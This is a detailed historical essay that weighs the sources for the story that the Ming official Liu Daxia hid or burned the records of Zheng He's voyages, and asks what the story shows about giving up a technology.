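# Liu Daxia and the Lost Records of Zheng He's Voyages as a Precedent for Giving Up a Technology

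## The Ming voyages and how they ended

According to several Ming and Qing texts, a eunuch at the Chinese court in the 1470s reminded the emperor of the fleets Zheng He had led across the Indian Ocean. The emperor asked the Ministry of War for the papers on their routes. Liu Daxia, an official there, had already hidden the papers, and he kept quiet while the minister had a clerk beaten and sent back to search for three days. The court let the matter drop, and in some versions Liu burned the papers so that nobody could raise it again.

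Writers who ask whether a society can give up a technology cite this story as a precedent for relinquishment, a deliberate decision to stop developing or using a technology that one could pursue. China had the strongest navy of its time, stopped sending it out, and then (on this reading) lost the means to start again because one man removed the records. The story combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the court asked for the voyage files, that Liu hid them, and that he destroyed them. There may also have been little left to revive, because officials had begun taking the fleet apart nearly forty years before Liu is supposed to have hidden the files.

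### The seven voyages

The treasure voyages were seven state expeditions to what the Chinese called the Western Ocean, roughly the South China Sea and the Indian Ocean. The Yongle emperor (reigned 1402–1424), who had taken the throne from his nephew in a civil war, ordered the first six. His grandson, the Xuande emperor (1425–1435), ordered the last.

| Voyage | Dates | Farthest reach | Recorded size |
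|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1405–1407 | Calicut, south-west India | about 27,800 men; 62 treasure ships plus support vessels |
| 2 | 1407–1409 | Calicut | probably 249 ships |
| 3 | 1409–1411 | Calicut | over 27,000 men; 48 treasure ships |
| 4 | 1413–1415 | Hormuz, Persian Gulf | 27,670 or 28,560 men; 63 treasure ships |
| 5 | 1417–1419 | Arabia and East Africa | no figures survive |
| 6 | 1421–1422 | Arabia and East Africa | no figures survive |
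| 7 | 1431–1433 | Hormuz, with squadrons to Arabia and East Africa | 27,550 men; over 100 large ships |

Histories often say the first fleet had 317 ships. Modern scholars reached that total by adding the 62 treasure ships to 255 vessels from separate building orders, which give no purpose for 250 of those vessels. Estimates of the largest ships' length range from "up to 70 metres" in Sixth Tone's *The Forgotten Legacy of China's Greatest Explorer* to over 400 feet (more than 120 metres) in the Association for Asian Studies' *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans*.

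Zheng He's fleets carried silk, porcelain and imperial letters abroad and brought back pepper, gems, foreign envoys and occasionally giraffes. They also carried an army, which destroyed a pirate fleet at Palembang on Sumatra, captured a king in Ceylon and defeated a claimant to a Sumatran throne. Wade's *The Zheng He Voyages* (2008) classes the voyages as military expeditions with political and commercial aims.

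Eunuchs ran the voyages. Zheng He, a Muslim from inland Yunnan, was captured by Ming troops as a boy and castrated. He made his name as a soldier serving the future Yongle emperor, but had no known experience of ocean sailing before the voyages. Chan Hok-lam (陳學霖, 2008), in *明代宦官與鄭和下西洋的關係*, an article on the eunuchs' part in the voyages, argues that his fellow commander Wang Jinghong, a eunuch from Fujian, supplied the seamanship and directed the pilots. Eunuchs were the emperor's private servants and answered to him alone. The commanders used his edicts to obtain money, goods and men, and other eunuchs sealed the returning ships and took charge of the cargo.

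### Stops, restarts and the dismantling

Emperors halted the voyages twice, in 1421 and 1424, before the voyages ended for good. In the spring of 1421, lightning set fire to three new halls of the Forbidden City. The Yongle emperor took the fire as a possible warning from Heaven and invited criticism, and his officials objected to the voyages. On 14 May he suspended them, along with the building of seagoing ships. He also jailed some of the critics, including Xia Yuanji, who managed the empire's finances. He did not recall the sixth voyage, which he had ordered ten weeks before the suspension, and it returned in September 1422.

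Early in 1424 the emperor sent Zheng He out again, on a mission to Palembang that historians do not usually count among the seven voyages. The emperor died that August. His son, the Hongxi emperor, owed his throne to the civil officials, and he ended the voyages on 7 September 1424, the day of his accession. He kept the fleet together as a garrison for Nanjing under Zheng He's command, so when the Hongxi emperor died within a year, his successor inherited the ships and crews. That successor, the Xuande emperor, ordered the seventh voyage in June 1430, soon after Xia Yuanji's death. The fleet left Nanjing in January 1431, and its commanders were back in the capital in July 1433. Zheng He had probably died at Calicut on the way home.

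The first two halts to the voyages had been reversed. After the Xuande emperor died in 1435, officials worked to make the third permanent. The new ruler, the Zhengtong emperor, was eight years old, and civil officials governed in his name. *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu, 2023) reconstructs their measures from the Veritable Records, the official daily chronicle that the court compiled for each reign after the emperor's death. The officials cancelled the plans for further voyages. In the third lunar month of 1435 they abolished the post of Commandant of Sea-going Vessels, and in the tenth they dismissed its troops. They had seagoing ships broken up or rebuilt as "fast boats" that could not sail the deep sea, arguing that this would help against pirates. Tax grain for Beijing now went by the Grand Canal instead of by sea, and the marines went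 to work on river transport.

The officials also cancelled most state production and purchase of silk, porcelain and ironware, and recalled the eunuchs who supervised it. The fleets had normally carried foreign envoys home, but envoys now had to change ships at Malacca. A delegation that once brought hundreds of people to the capital could now bring fewer than a dozen.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the list makes it look. The chronicle records that ships were broken up and converted for only one province, Zhejiang, and Siu takes that case as a sign of a wider policy. The court also kept coastal patrols. Seafaring outside the state's control grew as well. Smuggling increased in the late 1430s, often with local officials' connivance, and the court legalized private overseas trade in 1567.

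The palace also did not lose interest at once. In 1439 the young emperor ordered a seagoing ship for envoys from Bengal, and after he began ruling in his own right in 1442, he sent missions to Champa (in what is now southern Vietnam) and Sumatra. In 1449 he led an army against the Mongols, who captured him. Officials then tightened the limits on maritime trade again, and the northern frontier took priority. Chan adds that with Zheng He and Wang Jinghong dead, the palace had nobody left who could lead such an expedition. He also quotes a 1458 petition in which a senior eunuch complained that palace stocks had run down since the voyages stopped bringing in gold and pearls. The eunuch asked to send buyers to Yunnan instead of requesting a fleet, and the emperor agreed.

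### Why the voyages ended

Most accounts blame the end of the voyages on their expense. In 1939 the Dutch sinologist J. J. L. Duyvendak named heavy costs as a partial cause. Haraprasad Ray (1987), Robert Finlay (1992) and Edward Dreyer (2007) argue that the voyages did not overburden the treasury, and Ray even calls them profitable. Siu agrees with Ray and calculates a gross profit of 700 to 1,900 percent on the pepper that the court resold in China. But profit on pepper alone does not show that the voyages covered the expense of a fleet with 27,000 men aboard.

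Nobody can calculate whether the voyages made or lost money, because official sources leave out what the ships cost, what the fleets took from the storehouses and where the cargo went. Chan knows of only one figure for the money spent. The late Ming writer Wang Shixing wrote that the fleets took out more than seven million taels (ounces) of silver and brought back a little over one million, but where he got this is unclear. A modern estimate that Chan quotes puts the gains at more than ten million taels of silver, plus gold. Comparing that estimate with Wang's spending figure suggests a profit, but neither number is very reliable.

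Cost does not explain the timing well. The voyages stopped in 1424 and 1435, each time when a new emperor depended on his officials, and resumed when an emperor had more power over them. Siu explains this pattern as a contest over who controlled the money. The palace and the government shared the main treasuries, with eunuchs holding the keys and officials keeping the accounts. The Yongle emperor gave his eunuch commanders edicts that let them draw on these treasuries directly. When the fleets returned, the goods went into storerooms supervised by eunuchs, and officials could touch them only with the emperor's permission. So the government paid for the voyages and the emperor kept the proceeds, which he could spend on wars and palaces without asking anyone. The sums were a fairly small part of the budget, but the officials worried that the precedent would in time reduce them to collecting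 taxes for spending they had no say in.

Their conduct after 1435 fits this well. They audited the eunuchs' offices within a month of taking control. In 1436 they drafted an order in the boy emperor's name requiring Wang Jinghong to hand over three million catties of pepper and sappanwood, about 1,800 tonnes. That year they also gave the emperor a fixed income in silver, separate from public funds. They would have had less reason to do all this if they had merely thought the voyages wasteful.

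The historian Jung-pang Lo (1958), and later Ray, objected that the worst hostility between officials and eunuchs came long after the last voyage, and that Zheng He got on well with many senior officials. These objections weaken the idea of a simple feud more than the idea of a competition for revenue, which does not require personal dislike. Siu also acknowledges in a note that calmer seas after the 1420s, tension with the Mongols and the strained economy contributed. The fiscal account is probably the best explanation of when the voyages stopped, but it does not fully explain why.

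Kutcher's *Qing Dynasty Perceptions of Zheng He and His Voyages* (2020) found that leading Confucian thinkers of the late Ming and early Qing objected to the voyages because a eunuch had been in charge. They did not attack shipbuilding or contact with the outside world. This differs from the familiar account, in which Confucian officials despised trade and foreigners and turned China inward. Kutcher's chapter *A Time of Pure Yin* follows three of these thinkers, Wang Fuzhi, Huang Zongxi and Gu Yanwu, who lived through the dynasty's fall in 1644 and wanted few eunuchs and a palace kept apart from government. His work is good evidence of how seventeenth-century scholars remembered the voyages, but weaker evidence of motives in 1435. The critics of 1421, for example, had complained that tribute relations drained the country.

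On each of these explanations, the court's officials opposed a kind of expedition and the arrangement of money and power that came with it, not ocean-going ships as such.

### The Ministry of War in the 1470s

The story is set under the Chenghua emperor (reigned 1464–1487), son of the emperor whom the Mongols had captured. Eunuchs were powerful again. The best known of them, Wang Zhi, founded the Western Depot, a secret police office, according to his entry, *汪直*, in the Chinese Text Project's online library. Standing up to such men was a recognised way for a civil official to make a name. Wu Zhaofeng, in *以「攻宦」為名*, a study of the Chenghua-era official Wang Shu, describes criticising and impeaching eunuchs as a prominent and habitual part of Ming political life, and Wang Shu's reputation rested on it. A story in which a clever official thwarts a eunuch's scheme would have found a ready audience,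 whether or not it happened.

The Ministry of War was one of six ministries that ran the civil government. A minister headed it, with vice-ministers under him and bureau directors (*langzhong*) below them. Its Zhifang bureau dealt with maps and military operations, and in one later version of the story the voyage files were kept there. Liu directed a different bureau, the Chejia, which dealt with transport and couriers. Modern sceptics question whether he could have removed papers from another bureau's store.

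The ministry may have had few records to hide. Chan argues that because eunuchs ran the voyages as palace business, whatever records they kept stayed in the palace, and the ministries received little. He makes a partial exception for sailing routes (*shuicheng*), which the emperor requests in the earlier versions of the story. Chan notes that if the request really happened, it implies that the palace had no copy.

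Liu was born in 1436 (Chan gives 1437) at Huarong, in what is now Hunan. He came first in his provincial examination in 1459 and passed the highest examination, the *jinshi*, in 1464, according to the Chinese Text Project's *劉大夏* entry. A family chronicle dates the story of his defying a minister, Xiang Zhong, to 1473, when he was in his late thirties and about a decade into his career. Accounts that call him a vice-minister at this point give him the rank too early. He became minister of war only in the Hongzhi reign (1488–1505), at least fifteen years after that date. Siu makes a similar mistake, stating in a footnote that "high-ranking" officials ordered the archives destroyed. In the Ming text behind that footnote, as Chan quotes it, a bureau director hides the files and remarks that they ought to be destroyed.

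## How the story of Liu Daxia and the files took shape, 1475 to 1739

The oldest known account of Liu hiding the voyage files dates from about 1530, more than fifty years after the events it describes. In the same period, the Veritable Records credited him with hiding the ministry's papers on the war in Vietnam. Both stories circulated for the next two centuries, and later writers often mixed them. Shi Cunlong (施存龍, 2010), a retired researcher on maritime history, quotes most of the relevant passages in *盜走燒燬鄭和下西洋檔案的罪人是劉大夏、乾隆帝、永樂帝？*, an article on who, if anyone, stole and burned the files.

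### The Vietnam files

Ming armies conquered Annan, in what is now northern Vietnam, under the Yongle emperor, and the court gave it up under his grandson. The Ministry of War kept papers on the campaign. According to the story, a eunuch who wanted a second war asked for these papers about half a century after the withdrawal.

Yan Congjian, a scholar who passed the highest examination in 1559, gives one of the fuller accounts in his *Shuyu zhouzi lu* (殊域周咨錄), a survey of foreign countries finished about 1574. Annan had been attacking its southern neighbour Champa for years, and in 1480 Champa's envoys asked the Ming court to punish it. Wang Zhi, the eunuch who ran the Western Depot, proposed conquering Annan. Lu Rong, a director in the ministry's Zhifang bureau, objected that Annan had long been a loyal tributary and showed no sign of rebellion. Wang persisted, and passed on an imperial order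 to supply the number of troops mobilised in the Yongle period. Liu, whom Yan also places in the Zhifang bureau, hid the registers and quietly explained the dangers to the minister, Yu Zijun. Liu or Yu (the grammar leaves open which) then argued strongly against the plan, and the court dropped it.

The Veritable Records of the Zhengde reign (1506–1521) contain a shorter version. In it Wang Zhi, greedy for military merit, schemes to take Annan, and an order comes to look up the records of the Yongle mobilisation, but "Daxia hid them, and the matter was dropped" (大夏匿之，事遂寢). This is the most official of the Ming texts, though it isn't a contemporary record either, because its compilers worked after the emperor's death in 1521, at least forty years after the incident.

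Wang Shizhen, a sixteenth-century historian who rose to be minister of justice, retold the story in his biography of Liu. In his version, the eunuch wants the papers of the duke who had subdued Annan for the Yongle emperor. Liu refuses to produce them, and Liu's minister twice has a clerk beaten. Liu then tells the minister that once fighting breaks out, the south-west "will at once be pulp" (立糜爛矣). The minister is persuaded and drops the matter.

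Wang Shizhen, who was well informed about the court, left the voyage files out of Liu's biography. The gazetteers of Liu's home region, local histories that included the achievements of famous natives, also left them out. Shi reports that the Vietnam story appears in the Yuezhou prefecture gazetteer from the Longqing reign (1567–1572) and the Huarong county gazetteer of 1611. The Huarong compilers were writing about their county's most celebrated official some eighty years after the voyage story appeared, yet they mentioned only the Vietnam files.

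### The voyage files

The voyage story first appears in *Jiaowai nongtan* (郊外農談, roughly "Farm Talk from Beyond the Suburbs"), a book of private notes by an author whose name Shi gives as Zhang Tie (張鐵). Shi could not find out when Zhang wrote it, but estimates about 1530 from the date of an anthology, *Zhuoai yuji* (灼艾餘集), that reprinted the passage. Yan copied the story with small changes some forty years later, and modern historians usually quote his version. Hui Chun Hing (許振興, 2010) reproduces it in *《皇明祖訓》與鄭和下西洋*, an article on why Ming official histories have so little on the voyages.

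Yan put the scene in his entry on Calicut and a neighbouring country, after a summary of how the voyages had stopped, resumed and stopped again. At some point in the Chenghua reign, he writes, a eunuch who wanted to please the emperor brought up the Yongle precedent. The emperor issued an edict asking for "the sea routes of Zheng He's missions" (鄭和出使水程). Xiang Zhong, the minister of war, sent a clerk to search the old files in the storehouse. The clerk found nothing, because Liu, here director of the Chejia bureau, had already hidden them. Xiang had the clerk beaten and sent him back in. The search went on for three days without result, and Liu said nothing. Just then the remonstrating officials (臺諫), whose job was to criticise policy and conduct, objected to the plan and stopped it.

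Xiang still wanted to know how files could vanish from the ministry's storehouse, and he questioned the clerk. Liu, who was standing nearby, answered instead. He said that the voyages of Sanbao, the popular name for Zheng He, had used up several hundred thousand in money and grain, and that tens of thousands of soldiers and civilians had died. Even if the fleets came home with marvellous treasures, he asked, what good would it do the state? He called the voyages a bad policy that high ministers ought to oppose. "Even if the old files exist, we ought to destroy them" (舊案雖存，亦當毀之), he said, to pull the thing up by the root. Why keep asking where they had gone? Xiang was startled. He came down from his seat and told Liu that his hidden merit was no small thing and that the minister's post would soon be his. Yan adds that Liu did become minister of war.

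In Yan's scene, Liu hides the files and thinks they should be destroyed, but he does not burn them, and Yan does not say what became of them. Liu's wording is also ambiguous. 雖 can mean either "although" or "even if", so he may be admitting that the files exist or only supposing it. Xiang seems to take it as a confession, since he praises Liu for a good deed done in secret.

In Yan's account, the officials who objected to the expedition stopped it with their arguments while the clerk was still searching for the papers. Liu gained them three days at most by hiding the papers, and nobody at court concluded that a fleet could not sail without them. Yan did not write that China lost the ability to repeat the voyages, although some readers cite him for that claim.

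Xiang's prediction comes true, which suggests that a storyteller shaped the ending after Liu had reached the top of the ministry. The stated cost of several hundred thousand is also oddly low for seven expeditions. Shi suspects that a copyist wrote "ten" (十) instead of "thousand" (千), which would make the intended figure tens of millions. The only other figure for spending, Wang Shixing's seven million taels, falls between the two.

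Yan also changed whose papers the emperor wanted. In *Jiaowai nongtan*, the eunuch talks about a mission in the Xuande period (1426–1435) by "Wang Sanbao", who brought back countless treasures, and the emperor sends another eunuch to the ministry for Sanbao's route. Hui identifies this Wang Sanbao with Wang Jinghong, Zheng He's fellow commander. Read literally, the oldest version concerns the route of only one voyage, the seventh. Yan replaced Xuande with Yongle and Wang with Zheng He. Shi takes Wang's name to stand for the voyages in general, which may be right, but one commander's sailing route is much less than the entire archive of seven expeditions.

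### One incident or two

After the scene with Xiang Zhong, Yan summarised the Vietnam story again, this time citing *Zhuoai ji* (灼艾集), an anthology with nearly the same title as the one that had reprinted *Jiaowai nongtan*. He wrote that he was appending the Vietnam story "to await checking" (俟考) because it "resembles this" (與此相類), meaning the Xiang Zhong scene.

In both stories a eunuch proposes a foreign adventure, the palace asks for old papers as a guide, Liu hides them, and a minister comes to agree with him. Wang Shizhen's version of the Vietnam story also includes the beating of a clerk. The stories differ in the minister (Xiang or Yu), the bureau where Liu works, and what ends the plan. If hiding papers worked around 1475, Liu might have tried it again in 1480. Alternatively, a writer might have adapted the Vietnam story, which was already circulating, to the voyages. We can't tell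 which happened from the resemblance alone, but it would be a big coincidence if two ministers had each beaten a clerk over papers that Liu had hidden.

Shi found no mention of the story of Liu and the voyage files in writings by people who knew the ministry at the time. It is missing from *Shuyuan zaji* (菽園雜記), a book of miscellaneous notes by Lu Rong, who according to Yan argued against the Vietnam war. It is also missing from the memorial inscriptions that Li Dongyang wrote for Xiang Zhong's tomb and Lin Jun wrote for Liu's, although such inscriptions were meant to praise the dead and the story flatters both men.

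Shi also looked in the Veritable Records of the Chenghua reign and found no such incident. This is weaker evidence against the story than it seems, because his footnote lists only the volumes for 1476 and 1480, and the texts that give a year for the voyage story put it in 1473 or 1475. Official compilers had also written little about the voyages themselves. Hui counts only fourteen entries directly about them in the Veritable Records of the Yongle reign, when six of the seven fleets were ordered to sea.

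### From hiding to burning

The claim that Liu burned the files comes from *Kezuo zhuiyu* (客座贅語), a collection of private notes by Gu Qiyuan (1565–1628) from about 1617. Gu mentions the papers in passing while writing about the treasure shipyard. He writes that, by "old tradition" (舊傳), the registers were in the Zhifang bureau. In the Chenghua reign, he says, the palace ordered an inquiry into the precedents for sailing to the Western Ocean, and Liu, then a bureau director, "took [the registers] and burned them" (取而焚之).

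Gu mentions no clerk, search, conversation with the minister or remonstrating officials. He was writing about 140 years after the supposed event, and he doesn't identify the tradition or explain how it reached him. In the two older versions of the voyage story, Liu hides the files and says that they should be destroyed. Gu seems to have turned that remark into an act by having Liu burn them. The wording of *Jiaowai nongtan* may have contributed to the change. As Shi prints it, Liu's verb for "destroy" there is 燬, a character written with the sign for fire and often used for destruction by burning. Yan has the plainer 毀. A reader who remembered even part of the older wording could easily have concluded that Liu burned the files.

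Nothing in the passage points to a document or a witness, though Gu may have had a separate source, perhaps local stories from Nanjing, the fleet's old base. Burning the files would also have been much more serious for Liu than hiding them, because he could not have undone it if the minister or the emperor found out.

Gu regretted the loss. He supposed that the registers must have been full of strange and marvellous things, far outside ordinary experience, and that the fleets must have collected rarer goods than the grapes, pomegranates and ostrich eggs of earlier travellers' tales. He knew *Xingcha shenglan* (星槎勝覽), a surviving account by Fei Xin, who had sailed with the fleets, but found it too thin to replace the registers. Shi reads the remark about strangeness as Gu's guess at Liu's motive. It reads more naturally as Gu imagining papers he would have liked to see, since he ends by lamenting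 that future lovers of curiosities will have nothing to work from. On either reading the words are Gu's, and no Ming text that Shi quotes attributes them to Liu.

The story that Liu burned the files did not immediately replace the story that he hid them. Late in the Ming, Liu Shijie, a descendant of Liu Daxia's family, compiled a year-by-year biography of him, *Liu Zhongxuan gong nianpu* (劉忠宣公年譜). As Hui describes the biography, the emperor sends a eunuch to the ministry for the route "Wang Sanbao" took in the Xuande period, as in *Jiaowai nongtan*, and Liu hides the papers. The family was evidently proud of the deed without claiming that he burned them. The biography does not independently confirm the story, however, because the story had been in print for decades by then.

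### The 1475 entry and the official history

After the Ming fell in 1644, the new Qing dynasty commissioned a history of its predecessor, as was customary. The historian Wan Sitong produced an early draft, and editors under Zhang Tingyu revised it into the *History of Ming* (明史), published in 1739. Although it appeared almost a century after the dynasty fell, its compilers drew on official documents and accounts from the Ming period, as Wade (2018) points out in *The Ming shi Account of Champa*.

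Wan's draft mentions both sets of files, in different places. His annals of the Chenghua emperor contain an entry for the tenth lunar month of 1475: 命查西洋水程，將差寶船，兵部寢之. The emperor ordered a search for the sea routes to the Western Ocean because he was about to send out treasure ships, and the Ministry of War shelved the order. In this entry, Wan doesn't mention Liu, Xiang Zhong, a eunuch or any missing papers.

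Wan's entry is the best textual evidence for the first of the three claims, that the court asked for the files. It gives a month, and it appears in a chronicle of state business rather than an anecdote about a clever official. It also includes two details that are missing from both *Jiaowai nongtan* and Yan, that ships were about to sail and that the ministry shelved the order, so Wan may have had another source. But he was writing some two centuries later, and the entry, as Shi quotes it, gives no source. A historian who knew the story and wanted to keep only its plausible core might have written much the same thing.

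The entry gives little support to the second claim. Shi notes that the verb 寢 can mean setting an order aside, holding it back or concealing it. A ministry could do any of these without one of its directors secretly entering the storehouse. If the entry is accurate, the ministry as an institution resisted the emperor's request, but Liu's part is unproven.

Wan's biography of Liu uses the story about the Vietnam files. Wang Zhi asks the emperor for the old papers on the Yongle campaign, Liu hurriedly hides them, and Yu Zijun has the clerks beaten several times. Liu gives his warning about the south-west and then adds that whether the registers exist "is not worth asking" (不足詰也). This last remark is missing from Wang Shizhen's version, but it closely resembles the end of Liu's speech in *Jiaowai nongtan*, where he asks whether it is still worth finding out if the voyage files exist. Either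 the two stories had begun to mix by Wan's time, or both go back to a common source. The editors of 1739 kept the Vietnam version in Liu's biography and left out any hiding or burning of voyage files.

Vietnam was the easier subject for an official historian. Hui observes that two earlier histories of the dynasty, by Zhu Guozhen and Gu Yingtai, each have a chapter on the Vietnam wars but none on the voyages. The editors' choice is some evidence that they trusted the Vietnam story more, but they may also have wanted only one example of the same virtue.

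| Text | Written | Files | What happens | Who wants the files | Year given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengde Veritable Records | after 1521 | Vietnam | Liu hides them | Wang Zhi | none |
| *Jiaowai nongtan* | about 1530 | voyages (Wang Sanbao's route) | Liu hides them and says they should go | unnamed eunuch | "Chenghua reign" |
| Wang Shizhen's biography of Liu | 16th century | Vietnam | Liu hides them | Wang Zhi | none |
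| Yan Congjian, entry on Annan | about 1574 | Vietnam | Liu hides them | Wang Zhi | 1480 |
| Yan Congjian, entry on Calicut | about 1574 | voyages (Zheng He's routes) | Liu hides them and says they should go | unnamed eunuch | "Chenghua reign" |
| Gu Qiyuan | about 1617 | voyages | Liu burns them | the palace | "Chenghua reign" |
| Liu Shijie's family chronicle | late Ming | voyages (Wang Sanbao's route) | Liu hides them | the emperor, through a eunuch | 1473 |
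| Wan Sitong, annals | early Qing | voyages | the ministry shelves the order | the emperor | 1475 |
| Wan Sitong, biography of Liu | early Qing | Vietnam | Liu hides them | Wang Zhi | none |
| *History of Ming*, biography of Liu | 1739 | Vietnam | Liu hides them | Wang Zhi | none |

### Why the dates differ

The oldest versions of the voyage story date it only to a reign that lasted more than twenty years, so anyone who wanted an exact year had to find it elsewhere.

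The earliest date, 1473, comes from the family chronicle and is doubtful. The late Ming writer Li Zhi says in his biography of Xiang Zhong that Xiang, as minister of war, appointed Liu director of the Zhifang bureau in 1475. That does not strictly rule out an earlier incident while Liu was in the Chejia bureau, where *Jiaowai nongtan* and Yan place him. But Li's date agrees with the entry in Wan's annals, and 1475 is the best-supported year if the request happened at all. A modern writer, Zhou Ning, says Liu burned the files in 1474, but none of the Ming or Qing texts in Shi's article gives that year.

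The year 1480 is part of the story about the Vietnam files. Yan connects it with Champa's appeal for help and Yu Zijun's time as minister, so a retelling that dates the voyage files incident to 1480 has merged the two incidents.

The year 1477 probably comes from a similar mixture. Louise Levathes uses it in *When China Ruled the Seas*, and so does a 2005 book by Fang Zhongfu and others, which Shi suspects of borrowing from hers. Both name Wang Zhi as the eunuch who asked for the voyage files. The year fits him because he set up the Western Depot in 1477, but *Jiaowai nongtan* and Yan leave the eunuch in the voyage story unnamed, and Wang Zhi's name comes from the Vietnam story. In Levathes's account, as Shi quotes it from the Chinese translation, Wang Zhi asks for Zheng He's logs, and Liu removes them and gives Xiang Zhong the speech from Yan's scene. Liu also calls the papers strange and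 incredible, using words that Gu Qiyuan wrote about files Gu had never seen.

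## What modern historians have made of the story

Most Ming writers who told the story admired Liu for stopping a wasteful expedition. Opinion turned against him in the twentieth century, when Chinese writers began to see the voyages as a national achievement that the country had thrown away. In a 1904 article, the reformer Liang Qichao, in exile in Japan, asked why Columbus had countless successors and Zheng He had none. Hompot (2023), in *Mainland China's Global Historiography in Search of Grand Narratives*, traces much of the later debate to that article. Liang blamed China's ruling elites in general. The story that one official had burned the records was a simpler answer, and it also explained why historians had so few documents.

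### Historians who accepted the burning

Xiang Da of Peking University published a survey of the sources on the voyages in 1929. According to Shi, Xiang quoted only Gu Qiyuan's line about Liu taking the registers and burning them, and did not check it against older texts. He compared Liu to people who burn zithers and cook cranes, a stock phrase for philistines, and complained that historians had to make do with interpreters' memoirs and books by literary men.

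Yang Xi, of the Dalian maritime institute, went further in 1983. He quoted Yan Congjian's version, in which Liu only hides the files, but concluded that Liu had burned them and so ended any possibility of reviving Zheng He's enterprise for the rest of the dynasty. Yan's text supports neither conclusion. Two 1985 books that Hui cites were more careful. One, edited by Zhang Weihua, said only that nobody proposed going to the Western Ocean again after Liu hid the routes. In the other, Zheng Yijun argued that Liu could have hidden only the ministry's share of the papers, and that at least one set of sailing directions had escaped him.

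The version best known in English comes from Louise Levathes's *When China Ruled the Seas* (1994), which combines the two stories about Liu with Gu's remarks. She acknowledges in a note that Liu hides the papers in some histories and burns them in others, but in the main text she treats the loss of the logs as a tragic result of China's internal conflicts.

Gavin Menzies's bestseller *1421* (2002) claims that Zheng He's captains reached America and Australia, and relies on the story that officials destroyed the evidence in 1477. Finlay (2004), in *How Not to (Re)Write World History*, replied that many documents survive and that their dates leave no time for such a journey. They place the fleet at Sumatra around July 1422 and the last squadrons back in China on 8 October 1423.

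The most extravagant versions of the story appeared for the 600th anniversary of the first voyage, in 2005. In a book, Fang Zhongfu and others called Liu a thief who acted for private gain. According to an essay in the *People's Daily*, ministry officials burned the ships and the shipyards as well as the drawings and logs. Shi objects that the essay cites no source, and that even a scrapped ship is useful timber. Gu told his story in an entry about the treasure shipyard, which may be why the essay includes the shipyards in the burning.

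Hompot still repeats the story that the records were burned in his 2023 dissertation, and wrongly credits it to Yan, as Yang did forty years earlier. The number of modern authors who mention a fire is therefore not further evidence that there was one.

### The doubters

Wang Hongkai published the first of the sceptical articles discussed here in 1988, and Su Wanxiang followed in 1990. According to Chan's summary, they argued that the story is missing from official histories and from the early biographies of the people involved, and that it first appears about a century after the voyages. They thought it probably grew out of the Vietnam story. Shi Ziyu circulated a paper with a similar conclusion at a conference in Kunming in 1993.

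Wang and Su also argued that Liu, as director of the Chejia bureau, could not have entered the Zhifang bureau's storehouse. Shi Cunlong, the most thorough of the sceptics, drops this argument without saying so. He thinks Liu belonged to the Zhifang bureau, as stated in the *History of Ming*, and that the private notes are wrong about his post. If so, Liu had easy access to the storehouse. The argument is also weak because the clerk searches the ministry's storehouse in *Jiaowai nongtan* and in Yan's version, and only Gu, the least reliable of the three, places the files in the Zhifang bureau.

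Shi's 2010 article openly defends Liu as the victim of a miscarriage of justice. Shi quotes two Ming writers who praised Liu's character, and notes that when enemies at court later had Liu's property confiscated, they found that he was poor. This answers the charge of private gain, but it has no bearing on whether Liu hid the files, since the Ming versions of the story present hiding them as a virtue.

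### Shi Cunlong's arguments

Shi begins by noting that the Veritable Records don't mention any plan to revive the voyages. Such a plan would have involved money, ships, troops and appointments, so he thinks the compilers could hardly have missed it. He has a good precedent in a request from 1459, which the compilers recorded even though nothing came of it. The eunuch Fu An, who had complained the year before about the palace's shortage of gold, asked the throne to send officials to buy goods in the Western Ocean, as in the Yongle and Xuande reigns.

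A successful concealment would leave no record, which could explain the lack of evidence for Liu's part in the story, since only he and the minister knew about it. It is a weaker explanation for the missing records of the emperor's edict and the officials' repeated protests, which would have been public acts. But the 1459 request also gives the story some support, because it shows that eunuchs were trying to restart the voyages within a generation of the last one.

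The story's absence from the tomb inscriptions is harder to explain away. Liu died in 1516, so his inscription dates from within about fifteen years of the story's first appearance. The families' later behaviour suggests that they were not trying to hide the theft of government papers. Chan notes that a descendant of Xiang Zhong put the story into a family chronicle with a preface dated 1598, even though it shows Xiang being fooled by his subordinate. Liu's relatives did the same. If both families were willing to tell the story once it was in print, its absence from the inscriptions suggests that the writers had not heard it.

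Shi next argues that someone confused the voyage files with the Vietnam files. This is his best point, because the two stories match so closely. It explains Liu, the hiding and the beaten clerk, but not the 1475 entry in Wan Sitong's draft history, in which the emperor asks for the sea routes and the ministry shelves the order. A storyteller could have taken a real request from 1475 and attached Liu's famous trick to it. Nobody can prove this, but it would explain why Wan's entry doesn't mention Liu.

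Shi also thinks the archive was too big to steal, because seven large expeditions must have generated a mass of paper and a colleague such as Lu Rong would have noticed someone removing it. This is a strong objection to the claim that Liu destroyed all the records of the voyages. But the emperor in the early versions asks only for sailing routes, and in the oldest one he wants only the route of a single commander, a record small enough for one man to carry out under his arm.

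Shi also points out that the Ming code prescribed a beating for officials who lost documents concerning military affairs, money or grain, and asks why a sensible man with nothing to gain would take the risk. But Shi accepts that Liu hid the Vietnam files, which were military papers under the same code, so fear of punishment evidently didn't stop him then. The argument is stronger against the claim that Liu burned the voyage records than against the claim that he hid them, because he could have "found" a hidden file if the search became dangerous.

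Two more of Shi's arguments are weak. He says that the emperor and Wang Zhi would never have let Liu rise to minister after such a crime. But in the story neither of them finds out, the one superior who does is delighted, and Liu is promoted under a different emperor. Shi also says that everyone would have been watching Liu once he had said aloud that the files ought to be destroyed, but in the story he had already hidden them by then.

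### The sailing chart

Shi's only physical evidence is a chart of the route from Nanjing to East Africa, with directions and distances between ports. Mao Yuanyi printed it in the *Wubei zhi* (武備志), a military compendium that he presented to the throne in 1628. Shi asks where Mao got the chart if Liu had burned the voyage files in the 1470s.

Mao didn't say where he got the chart. Xiang Da believed the records were burned, but still thought the chart came either from the ministry's archive or from Hu Zongxian, a sixteenth-century commander whom Mao's grandfather had served as an adviser. Shi replies that Hu must have got it from the ministry too, but this is an assumption, because the eunuchs who ran the voyages or the pilots who sailed the ships could also have kept a copy. Hompot adds that, according to recent research, Mao's grandfather probably had nothing to do with the chart, which weakens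 the link to Hu.

A second version of the chart survives in another Ming work, the *Nanshu zhi* (南樞志). Roderich Ptak (2015), reviewing a study of the chart by Zhou Yunzhong, notes that the two versions differ in dozens of place names and spellings. These differences show that more than one version was in circulation, though they don't prove that the two descend from separate originals. Zhou dates the original to between the sixth and seventh voyages and does not identify its author. On that dating, the chart cannot record the seventh voyage, whose route the emperor requests in *Jiaowai nongtan*. Liu could therefore have hidden or burned the record of that route while the chart survived elsewhere, so the chart rules out only the claim that he destroyed everything.

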